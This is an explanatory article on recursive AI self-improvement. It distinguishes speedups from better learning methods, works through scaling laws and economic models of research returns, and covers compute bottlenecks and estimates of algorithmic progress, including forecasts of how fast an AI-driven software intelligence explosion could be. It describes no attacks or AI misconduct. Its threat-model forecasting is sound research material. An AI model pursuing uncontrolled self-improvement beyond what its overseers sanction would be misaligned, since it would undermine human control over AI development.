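# Efficiency optimizations and capability-improving discoveries in recursive AI improvement

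## Three ways to improve an AI system

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help make better AI systems, which can then help make even better ones. AI systems already write code for the companies that build them, tune the programs that run on AI chips and propose changes to how new models learn. Some of these contributions make an existing computation run faster, so a company gets the same model sooner or for less money. Others change how a model learns, so it becomes more capable than the old method would have made it on the same budget. This difference matters for forecasts because speedups run out once the chip is fully busy, while nobody has identified a comparable limit on better ways of learning.

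### How much feedback counts

Writers disagree about how strong the feedback must be for a process to count as recursive improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term broadly, both for an AI that rewrites its own files and for one that builds an entirely new system. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is about as broad, and adds that "self" means only that the process feeds back into itself, with no further philosophical meaning. Recursive improvement in this broad sense is not new. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

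Others define the term much more strictly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves it in *When AI builds itself* for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that the field has not reached that point. A note by researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, records another usage, in which the feedback must be strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes two versions from Jack Clark of Anthropic, a "maximalist" one in which an AI designs its successor alone and a "prosaic" one in which the productivity of AI companies merely compounds. Usage in the technical literature is also inconsistent. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), who surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, complain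 that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-play" conflate very different ambitions, from a model that revises its own answers to one that conducts AI research.

These definitions combine two separate questions: how much of the work humans still do, and whether progress speeds up. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good assumed that the answers go together, and that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that full automation may not speed up progress if each new idea is harder to find than the last. They avoid the disputed term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, which is progress that speeds up while outside inputs such as chips and human researchers stay fixed. The broad definition is still more useful for sorting discoveries,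 because it covers both small speedups and new architectures and leaves open whether progress accelerates.

### What training does and what it costs

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. For a language model, the training program feeds in a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the fragment that actually came next more likely. It repeats this over an enormous body of text.

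The running score, called the loss, is the average across fragments of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A lower loss is better. A loss of 1.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15% for the right fragment.

Engineers count the work of training in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. How long the work takes is another matter, because chips never reach their advertised speed. They wait for data to arrive from memory, or for other chips to finish. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a program achieves, and it cannot exceed 100%. So

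$$\text{training time} = \frac{\text{training compute in FLOP}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak rate per chip} \times \text{utilization}}$$

A hypothetical training run needs $10^{25}$ FLOP and uses 10,000 chips, each with a peak rate of $10^{15}$ operations a second. The finished model is the same at any utilization, but the run takes about 29 days at 40% utilization, 19 days at 60%, and nearly 12 days even at 100%.

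### Three kinds of gain, and how to tell them apart

A *throughput gain* lets a system compute the same mathematical result in less time or at lower cost. It usually comes from a better kernel, a small program that carries out one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on an AI chip. A child learning to read from flash cards, by memorising the look of each word, makes a similar gain if her older brother lays out the cards for her. She gets through the same pack sooner and knows the same words at the end.

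A *compute-efficiency gain* is an improvement to the learning method that lets a system reach the same performance with fewer training operations. If the brother took out the cards his sister already knows, she would reach the same vocabulary with half the cards.

A *capability-ceiling gain* gives performance that the old method could not reach with any feasible amount of compute. Once the child learns the sounds of the letters, she can read words that are not on any card. To do the same by memorising, she would need a card for every word in the language.

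Throughput gains amount to running the same computation faster. Compute-efficiency and capability-ceiling gains amount to learning better, and better training data belongs with them as much as better algorithms do. Three tests, taken in order, sort most discoveries:

1. Is the computed result unchanged? If it is, apart from tiny rounding differences, the discovery is a throughput gain and the sorting stops.
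2. At equal FLOP, does the model perform better? If it does, the method of learning has improved.
3. Could the old method catch up with more compute? If a feasible amount would do, the gain is one of compute efficiency. If not, the new method has raised the ceiling.

The order of the tests matters because an arithmetic shortcut that gives the same product with fewer multiplications would also pass the equal-FLOP test. The saved operations could be used for more training. But the first test shows that the model learns nothing from the shortcut itself.

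This three-way split is not standard. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026), a self-described outsider to model training, sorts the progress of language models into five groups: improvements to the core learning algorithm, methods that let a model handle longer texts, "optimizations", better data, and changes that cannot be measured as efficiency gains. His "optimizations" are close to throughput gains. They include FlashAttention, a faster way to compute one step inside a language model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes FlashAttention as saving time and energy without changing the FLOP count.

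The classic measurement of compute efficiency comes from image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted the operations that later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network. By 2019 the number had fallen 44-fold. The best network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes over the training images than AlexNet, and each pass took half as many operations. GoogLeNet, an earlier design, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each took more than twice as many operations, for a net 4.3-fold gain.

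One comparison in the same work shows efficiency and ceiling coming apart. A network called VGG-11 ended up more accurate than AlexNet, yet it needed more compute than AlexNet to reach every level of accuracy that AlexNet could reach. Someone who stopped both runs early would have called VGG-11 a step backwards. (The comparison is between two networks of fixed size. A larger AlexNet might have closed some of the gap, so it doesn't prove a capability-ceiling gain in the strict sense.)

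Price is a poor guide to these improvements because it reflects better chips, cheaper cloud computing and higher utilization as well as better learning. Hernandez and Brown found that the operations needed to match ResNet-50, another image network, fell tenfold, while entrants in a public contest cut the dollar cost of the same target 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60.

### One scaling law, worked through

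A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its training compute, size or data. Researchers train a series of models from small to large, plot the loss of each against the compute it used, and draw the curve that fits best. Such a curve often has this form, where $L$ is the loss and $C$ the training compute:

$$L(C) = E + k \, C^{-0.05}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have this much loss. Gundlach and colleagues put $E$ at 1.9 in their experiments on small language models. The second term is the reducible loss, which shrinks as compute grows, and the constant $k$ sets its size.

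The exponent of −0.05 is invented to keep the numbers round. With it, each doubling of compute multiplies the reducible loss by $2^{-0.05}$, or 0.966, a cut of about 3.4%. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 20 doublings, or about a million times the compute. Real curves tend to be steeper. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.093, which gives a cut of about 6% per doubling, and they cite another study, on different data, that found 0.154, which gives about 10%.

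A throughput gain does not move this curve. Suppose engineers raise utilization from 40% to 60% in the invented run above. The company can finish ten days early, or it can keep the chips busy for the full 29 days and perform 1.5 times as many operations, which moves the run further along the same curve and lowers the reducible loss by 2%. Even perfect utilization would allow only 2.5 times the original number of operations and lower the reducible loss by 4.5%. Cunningham and colleagues likewise note that a kernel running at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed.

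A compute-efficiency gain moves the curve itself. If a new method needs a third of the operations, the whole curve shifts to the left by a factor of three, and at any given FLOP count the reducible loss is 5.3% lower. The old method can still match it by tripling its compute. (Some methods also make the curve steeper, so that the gain grows with scale.)

A capability-ceiling gain can take two forms on the graph. In one, the new method lowers the floor. If the old curve levels off at a loss of 2.0 and the new one at 1.8, no amount of compute will bring the old method to 1.9. In the other, the floor stays the same, but the old method would need an impractical amount of compute to catch up. For example, if a new method halves the reducible loss at equal FLOP, the old method would need a million times the compute to match it, and the hypothetical run would go from 29 days to more than 80,000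 years on the same chips.

That second form is a matter of degree and depends heavily on the slope. With an exponent of 0.154, halving the reducible loss takes only about 90 times the compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the compute in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, a pace that would close a 90-fold gap in three years. Even a millionfold gap would close in a little over nine years if money, chips and electricity held out that long, which is doubtful. The line between improving efficiency and raising the ceiling therefore moves with compute budgets, so a claim that a discovery raised the ceiling needs to include how much compute the old method would have needed to get the same result.

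### Putting a gain into one number

Researchers often summarize how much better a new method is with a single number, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match the new method. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function $f(C)$ such that the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ performs as well as the old one with compute $C$. If the gain is the same at every scale, $f$ is a constant. For the method above that needs a third of the operations, the gain is 3.

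An experimenter can measure the gain by changing one component of the training method and comparing the compute that each version needs to reach the same loss. Published results sometimes allow an estimate without a new experiment. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) looks for cases in which a smaller model with an enhancement outperforms a larger model without it. If the enhanced model used $10^{22}$ FLOP and the plain one $5 \times 10^{22}$, then the enhancement is equivalent to at least a fivefold increase in compute on that task.

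Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software. If a method is three times as efficient as an older one, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP has an effective compute of $3 \times 10^{25}$, the amount the older method would need to match it. A post in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter describes this as, in effect, a larger compute budget. Hernandez and Brown gave an early estimate of the growth in effective compute. Compute in the largest experiments had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and efficiency on their image task had improved 25-fold, so effective compute had risen about 7.5 million times. They called the figure speculative, since it applies a rate from image recognition to the game-playing and language systems that were then the largest.

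Throughput gains should enter this product only once, through the raw compute, because busier chips perform more operations. Byrnes describes a company that trains at 60% utilization, then buys more chips, and utilization falls to 40% because the chips are hard to connect. Its engineers get utilization back to 60%. They may well record this as a 1.5-fold improvement in software, but an outsider sees more chips running at the same utilization as before. Multiplying the 1.5 by the growth in compute would count the gain twice.

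The multiplier can lose its meaning for capability-ceiling gains. Hernandez and Brown imagine scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, until it played the board game Go as well as AlphaGo, the program that later mastered it. They suggest that this might easily have taken a thousand times as much compute or more, and that in other cases the multiplier would be astronomical and not very informative. They recommend looking at the whole curve instead. Their own 44-fold figure leaves out whatever it took to make AlexNet's accuracy possible, and they suspect, without having measured it, that this missing part was larger.

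Quantization is a borderline case. It stores and processes a model's numbers with fewer bits each, for instance 8 instead of 16, so that chips move less data and can often do more operations per second. The coarser rounding changes the computed result, so quantization fails the first test under a strict reading. It makes the model faster but does not make it learn better, since performance at equal FLOP is usually the same or a little worse. Byrnes classes it as an optimization with a hard limit, because a number cannot have fewer than one bit and 16 bits can be halved only four times. Hernandez and Brown also exclude lower precision from their efficiency count, along with kernels and utilization. Where the loss of quality is too small to matter, it makes sense to call quantization a throughput gain. But when a new chip supports a coarser number format, its higher peak rate may already include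 the saving, so counting quantization separately could count the saving twice.

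## What a self-improvement loop needs

When AI systems do AI research, two effects pull against each other. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and together they find improvements faster. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more work. A standard economic model of innovation puts both effects into one equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

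$A$ is software efficiency, meaning how much useful AI work a fixed set of chips can do. $L$ is the research input, for example the number of researchers. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much adding researchers helps, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. At $\beta = 0$, a team of constant size raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. At $\beta = 1$, it adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage gain shrinks.

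### When progress speeds up

Suppose that AI systems do all the research and the hardware stays fixed. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, so $L$ is proportional to $A$. In suitable units the two are equal, and the growth rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{A^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}}{A} = A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

This rate rises with $A$ if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. Economists usually express this condition in terms of the returns to research, $r = \lambda/\beta$, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

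Each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. Take $\beta = 1$. With $\lambda = 1.2$, $r$ is also 1.2 and the factor is $2^{-0.2}$, or 0.87. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes about 10.4 and the third 9.1. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into less than eight years, which is impossible, so the equation must fail somewhere along the way. With $\lambda = 0.8$ the factor is 1.15. The doublings take 12 months, 13.8 and 15.8, and the tenth takes three and a half years. (Forecasters usually assume that $\lambda$ is below 1. In that case $r$ can exceed 1 only if $\beta$ is smaller still.)

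Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the same race by counting research papers. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many would fit into eight months.

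A loop with $r$ below 1 can still produce fast progress for a while. Forethought calculates that if $r = 0.7$ and the first doubling takes one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

### Why speedups run out

The equation puts no limit on $A$, but throughput gains soon reach one. Raising utilization from 40% to 100% gives a 2.5-fold gain, which is only 1.3 doublings, so a loop that ran only on better utilization would stop there. A higher $r$ would get the loop to that limit sooner without raising it.

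Other throughput gains add a little to this. Quantizing from 16 bits to one would add four more doublings if each halving of the bit width doubled the speed with no loss of quality, which is unrealistic. Even then, the total would be 5.3 doublings, or a 40-fold gain.

Individual speedups can be very small by comparison. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites a 1% cut in training time, found by Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, as an example of AI speeding up AI research. Halving the training time would take about 70 such cuts.

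A series of speedups can also go on forever and still have a finite total. Say that an AI finds a speedup of 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, each half the size of the last:

$$1.10 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times 1.0125 \times \cdots \approx 1.21$$

The AI keeps finding speedups forever, but the chips never do more than about 21% more work than at the start. Under a hard limit like full utilization, any endless series of speedups has to shrink similarly, because equal speedups would eventually exceed the limit.

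Such a series raises the level of progress but not its long-run growth rate. If a company's research input grows steadily because it keeps hiring people and buying chips, then in the model its software efficiency eventually grows at $r$ times the rate of that input. The 21% speedup raises the research input once but doesn't change how fast it grows afterwards. Software efficiency therefore grows faster for a time and then returns to its old growth rate. If $r$ is 0.8, it ends up about 17% higher than it would have been without the speedup.

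### The links in the loop

The simple model assumes that every gain in efficiency goes straight into more research. Cunningham and colleagues split that step in two: better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more algorithms. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by 1%. Progress in algorithms then accelerates by itself if

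$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $C$ is AI capability and $\dot{A}$ is the rate of improvement, $dA/dt$. The first term is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, which is $1-\beta$ in the simple model. The product is the loop through capability, which multiplies how much capability rises with efficiency by how much discovery rises with capability. It equals $\lambda$ in the simple model, so the condition is again $\lambda > \beta$.

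One weak link can break the loop. In an invented example, the direct effect is 0.5 and the two links are 0.8 and 0.7, so the total is 1.06, just enough for acceleration. If capability then helps research only half as much, perhaps because the remaining work needs human judgement, the total falls to 0.78.

Cunningham and colleagues also write the condition as a product of three factors, which must exceed 1: the returns to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. So even high returns to research may not be enough if the other two factors are small. (Their rough calibration puts current AI below the threshold.)

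These elasticities can change as AI improves, and an acceleration may turn out to be a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose that training depends on two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that process's compute use by a factor of 10, the total falls from 100 units to 55. If AI cuts it by a factor of 100, the total falls to 50.5. As AI improves that process further, the overall gain approaches a factor of 2 but can't exceed it.

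AI will probably improve at specific optimization tasks without improving at every kind of algorithmic research. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where checking a result takes little time and compute, as in making finished models run faster, and less where checking takes a lot, as in designing architectures (how the parts of a network are arranged). A programmer can test a new kernel by comparing its output and speed with the old one's. Testing an architecture requires training models with it, perhaps large ones. If this is right, the improvements that AI finds first will tend to be the ones with the smallest maximum gains.

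### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody has yet observed a loop that AI runs alone, so estimates of $r$ come from human research. If the number of researchers in a field doubles and efficiency doubles 1.4 times over the same period, $r$ is about 1.4. Forethought's main evidence is Epoch AI's central estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, which has a wide range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical formulas.

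Forethought estimates that $r$ for AI software is roughly 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if hardware stays fixed. The second range includes values on both sides of the threshold, and the data behind both estimates are weak. Head count is a poor measure of how good the researchers were. The vision data measure the compute needed to train a model, while the simplest loop depends on the compute needed to run one. Researchers also had more compute every year, which may explain some of their discoveries.

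A later model, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), arrives at a median $r$ of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It starts from the vision estimate and adjusts it step by step:

| Step | $r$ after the step |
|---|---|
| Estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI researchers more capable (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools bring further gains (× 1.45) | 4 |
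| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers lose the easy finds that each new scale of hardware used to offer (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Easy finds run out before AI takes over the research (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

The factor of 2 for capability is a compromise between about 1.7, from toy experiments, and about 2.5, from studies of human productivity. If better training gave a company only more copies of the same AI researcher, the factor would be 1. The estimate would then come out near 0.6, and progress would slow down from the start. So the case for an accelerating loop depends heavily on AI researchers getting better at their work, and the factor for that improvement is one of the least certain numbers in the estimate.

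Even with $r$ at 1.2, the acceleration is mild. The model assumes that returns from adding researchers diminish quickly, and at its median values each doubling initially takes about 97% as long as the last. $r$ also falls steadily as software approaches its limits, dropping below 1 about a sixth of the way there. Most of the speed comes from the initial jump, when 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each human researcher. The median guess is that this makes software progress eight times as fast. Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

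### Does the loop need better learning?

Throughput gains have a low ceiling, but they make all later progress arrive sooner if better learning already keeps $r$ above 1. A company that raises utilization from 40% to 100% can run 2.5 times as many AI researchers and 2.5 times as many experiments for them. With $\lambda = 1.2$, a 2.5-fold increase in research input makes progress about three times as fast ($2.5^{1.2} \approx 3$), so a doubling that would have taken 12 months takes four.

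In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues add a separate feedback loop for the efficiency of running finished models. As AI gets cheaper to run, a company can run more of it, and the extra AI researchers can improve training methods as well. This adds to the main loop and could push a system past the threshold when better training alone would not. They think the effect is weak at present. In an experiment by METR, AI agents that tried to speed up a small training run found cheap improvements early, then made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending.

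The growth estimates combine both kinds of gain, so they can't be used to tell which matters more. Forethought counts software as twice as good if the same compute can run twice as many copies of an AI, or if some other improvement is equally useful. A faster kernel and a better learning algorithm therefore both raise the same variable. In the toy example with research papers, the number of AI researchers grows but their individual productivity doesn't, and progress can still explode. In models like these, the important difference between the two kinds of gain is how far each can go.

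Learning efficiency seems to have much more room to improve. Forethought compares AI training with human learning, which takes perhaps $10^{24}$ FLOP over a lifetime. If the first AI that can fully take over AI research needs $10^{28}$ FLOP of training, it learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person does. Forethought thinks the gap could be anywhere from 100 to a million times.

The brain is probably not the limit either. It has around $10^{14}$ synapses but takes in only about $10^9$ data points in 30 years, counting one per second. A common rule for training language models is to use about 20 tokens of text per parameter. If the same rule applied to brains, which is far from certain, longer training alone could make learning 10 to 100,000 times more efficient. Better study material might improve efficiency by a further factor of 3 to 300, and removing biological constraints such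 as slow nerve signals by another factor of 3 to 100.

After some trimming for double counting, the authors place the limits of software 6 to 16 factors of ten beyond that first AI. This is 20 to 53 doublings, compared with 1.3 for utilization. They admit that much of the estimate is guesswork. The largest historical gain they cite, a 100-fold improvement in the efficiency of training GPT-2 over three years, is far below even the low estimate. But even if the estimate were several factors of ten too high, better learning would have more room for gains than utilization. That room is also finite, since no software could make a pocket calculator think like a human expert.

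So a loop that runs for many doublings on fixed hardware probably needs better learning. Continued compute-efficiency gains might be enough, even without any capability-ceiling gains. But better learning does not guarantee acceleration. With $r$ at 0.7, each doubling would take longer than the last even if learning could improve forever.

### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers also need to run experiments, and experiments take compute. If a company adds a million AI researchers but no chips, most of them may have little to do but wait for results. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses this objection with a formula that economists use for labour and machinery:

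$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

$Y$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ is compute and $L$ is the amount of research labour. $\rho$ describes how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If it is negative, progress requires both. If compute stays at 1 while $L$ grows without limit, the labour term vanishes and $Y$ approaches $2^{-1/\rho}$. For $\rho = -0.2$ this limit is 32, so even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about 30 times as fast as today. For $\rho = -0.4$, which matches an estimate for American manufacturing, the limit is about 6. With research input stuck at the limit, progress would then slow down as improvements got harder to find.

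Whitfill and Wu find that if compute and labour can easily replace each other, the condition for the loop to accelerate is still that $r$ exceeds 1. In an intermediate case, $r$ is multiplied by the share of research that depends on labour, so if that share were one third, $r$ would have to exceed 3. If compute and labour cannot replace each other at all, the loop accelerates only if improvements get easier to find over time, which they consider fairly implausible.

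They then tried to find out which case applies, using 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If these companies used much more compute per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages, the two are probably good substitutes. The measure is the elasticity of substitution, where values above 1 mean that the inputs can replace each other and values near 0 mean that they cannot. Using raw compute, they got 2.58. When they instead counted experiments near the scale of each company's largest models, they got −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that more researchers are useless without more such experiments.

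The data don't show which of these results is right. For lack of better information, Whitfill and Wu assume that every company in every year spent a third as much compute on research as on training, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption nearly determines the number of large experiments. It also conflicts with a later estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%.

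Forethought replies that $\rho$ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. The manufacturing estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. They also describe the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. These researchers could stop unpromising experiments early, or work on prompting and tools, which need less compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

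That last point holds only if smaller experiments are informative. Whitfill and Wu point out that more efficient algorithms raise the effective size of the largest training run as much as that of the experiments, so the number of experiments *near that size* stays the same. The same is true of a faster kernel if the company uses it for both the largest run and the experiments. Forethought answers that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments shrank because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. Also, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute.

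These are good reasons to doubt a bottleneck as tight as the one in manufacturing, but they do not rule out a looser one, especially since there is evidence that past algorithmic gains depended on growing compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version in which capability is $\min(A,T) \times T$, where $T$ is training compute. Better algorithms raise $A$, which helps only until $A$ reaches $T$. After that, capability improves only with more chips. But they also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms for large scales because their compute kept growing, and that researchers with a fixed supply might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

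Training time could also slow the loop, since the largest models take months to train. A company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. For example, Forethought suggests using a 30-fold gain to make a run three times shorter while giving the model ten times the effective compute. Training time would then delay an acceleration rather than prevent it, as long as runs can keep getting shorter.

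After accounting for the compute objection, Forethought tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

### "Lossy" self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, agrees that AI is already helping to improve AI, but expects much of the gain to be lost in the process. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He argues that AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss on test data, but the people who build leading models have to improve many things at once, and a lower loss does not always make a model more useful. AutoML, the automated search for architectures and training settings, drew great excitement during his doctorate from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed how he worked.

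He also doubts that huge numbers of agents would help much. A researcher gains a lot from three or four, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 tasks a day. Agents built on similar models also tend to come up with similar solutions. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a tenth of a job cannot run in parallel, extra workers can never make the whole job more than ten times as fast. In the growth equation, this means a low $\lambda$. People will also still decide who gets the compute, since companies are unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth of it to agents working entirely alone.

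Lambert argues from experience and offers no measurements. His argument also partly concerns a period when people still supervise the research, whereas Forethought's main model begins after AI has replaced them. He may be right about the next few years, but that would not settle what happens after full automation.

He expects automated engineering to raise utilization and let companies run more experiments, but he treats this as a fixed improvement in the pace of research. He also expects AI to take over the tuning of training settings and some decisions about architecture. He doubts that it will produce paradigm shifts, such as models that continue to learn after training. If he is right, AI will find plenty of throughput and compute-efficiency gains, but most capability-ceiling gains will still have to come from people.

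## From LSTM to transformer

In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network architecture that soon replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory) in language modelling. Many of the best language models had been LSTMs until then. Several groups have since tried to measure how much this change improved language models. Their results help to separate the contributions of more hardware, more efficient learning and higher capability ceilings to past progress.

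### How the two architectures process text

An LSTM processes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It keeps a running summary of the text in a fixed-length list of numbers. At each token it erases part of the summary, adds something new and passes the result to the next step. In the sentence "The keys that the plumber left on the counter are missing," the network must keep the information that the subject was "keys" through seven steps of erasing and adding to predict "are" rather than "is".

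A transformer keeps a separate set of numbers for every token. An operation called self-attention scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then draws information from them in proportion to their scores. An earlier word can therefore influence the prediction directly, however many words lie in between. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a passage twice as long needs four times as many.

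Transformers also train faster than LSTMs. An LSTM must finish each token before starting the next, which leaves much of a modern chip idle. During training, a transformer can process all the tokens of a passage at once, which keeps the chip busier. This part of its advantage works like a throughput gain. Estimates that count FLOP leave it out and measure only whether a transformer learns more from the same number of operations.

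Transformers may not be more efficient than LSTMs when trained with little compute. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, cite earlier work in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scales, and they attribute this to the overhead of self-attention.

### Estimates from past models

Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Chips improving at the pace of Moore's law would have gained 11-fold over the same period, so better methods contributed more than better chips on this task. The exact factor depends on how long AlexNet was trained. It had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. The choice of accuracy target matters even more. In *Algorithmic progress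 in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimate that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on an image task halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved in less than a month.

Progress in translation was faster. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the transformer matched Seq2Seq, an LSTM-based system from 2014, with 61 times less compute. Sanderson and colleagues compare the transformer with stronger rivals and estimate that it needed 20 to 50 times less. Their lower figure comes from English-to-French translation, where the best earlier system took $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP to train and the smaller of the two original transformers took $3.3 \times 10^{18}$. The upper figure compares the larger transformer with an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined. Ensembles use a lot of compute for the accuracy they gain, so this comparison probably overstates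 the transformer's advantage.

These figures leave out the value of reaching each result for the first time, which Hernandez and Brown guess may have been worth another factor of 100 or more.

For language models, the most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023 and started from a scaling law in which the loss depends on the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

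$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

They then let $N$ and $D$ count for more each year, as if newer methods made models and datasets larger, and estimated the rate of increase. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months.

From 2014 to 2023, this rate compounds to a 22,000-fold gain, while training compute grew about a millionfold. (Gundlach and colleagues date the 22,000-fold gain to 2012–2023 and estimate that compute grew ten-millionfold.) Together, these give a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute, or about 34 doublings. Software contributed 14 of these. If chips improved at the pace of Moore's law, about 32-fold in ten years, they contributed around 5. The other 15 came from spending on more chips and longer training runs.

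The 22,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues found no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain in their data, and they warn that recent methods may do little for small models. Versions of their equation in which the scaling curves change slope over time fitted almost as well as the version with a constant rate. The data are therefore consistent with either a steady flow of discoveries or a few discoveries that became more valuable as models grew.

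### A possible bias

Estimates of this kind attribute to algorithmic progress any improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure productivity. The method works only if the quality of a company's algorithms is unrelated to how much compute and data it uses, apart from the general trend over time. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) doubts that this condition holds, because companies decide how much to train after seeing how good their algorithms are.

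If a company with better algorithms can release a leading model with less data, the largest datasets will tend to belong to companies with worse algorithms. Data then looks less useful than it is, and the equation overestimates algorithmic progress because improvements that came from more data are counted as effects of the passage of time. If the best algorithms and the largest datasets usually go together, the equation underestimates algorithmic progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could appear as 93% or as 16.5%, depending on the direction of the bias.

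Whitfill does not know which direction is right. His one clue is that controlled experiments with a fixed algorithm put the exponent for data, $\beta$, at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. This exponent is in the denominator of the estimated rate of progress, so the rate could be about nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would rise from eight months to six years, and the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold.

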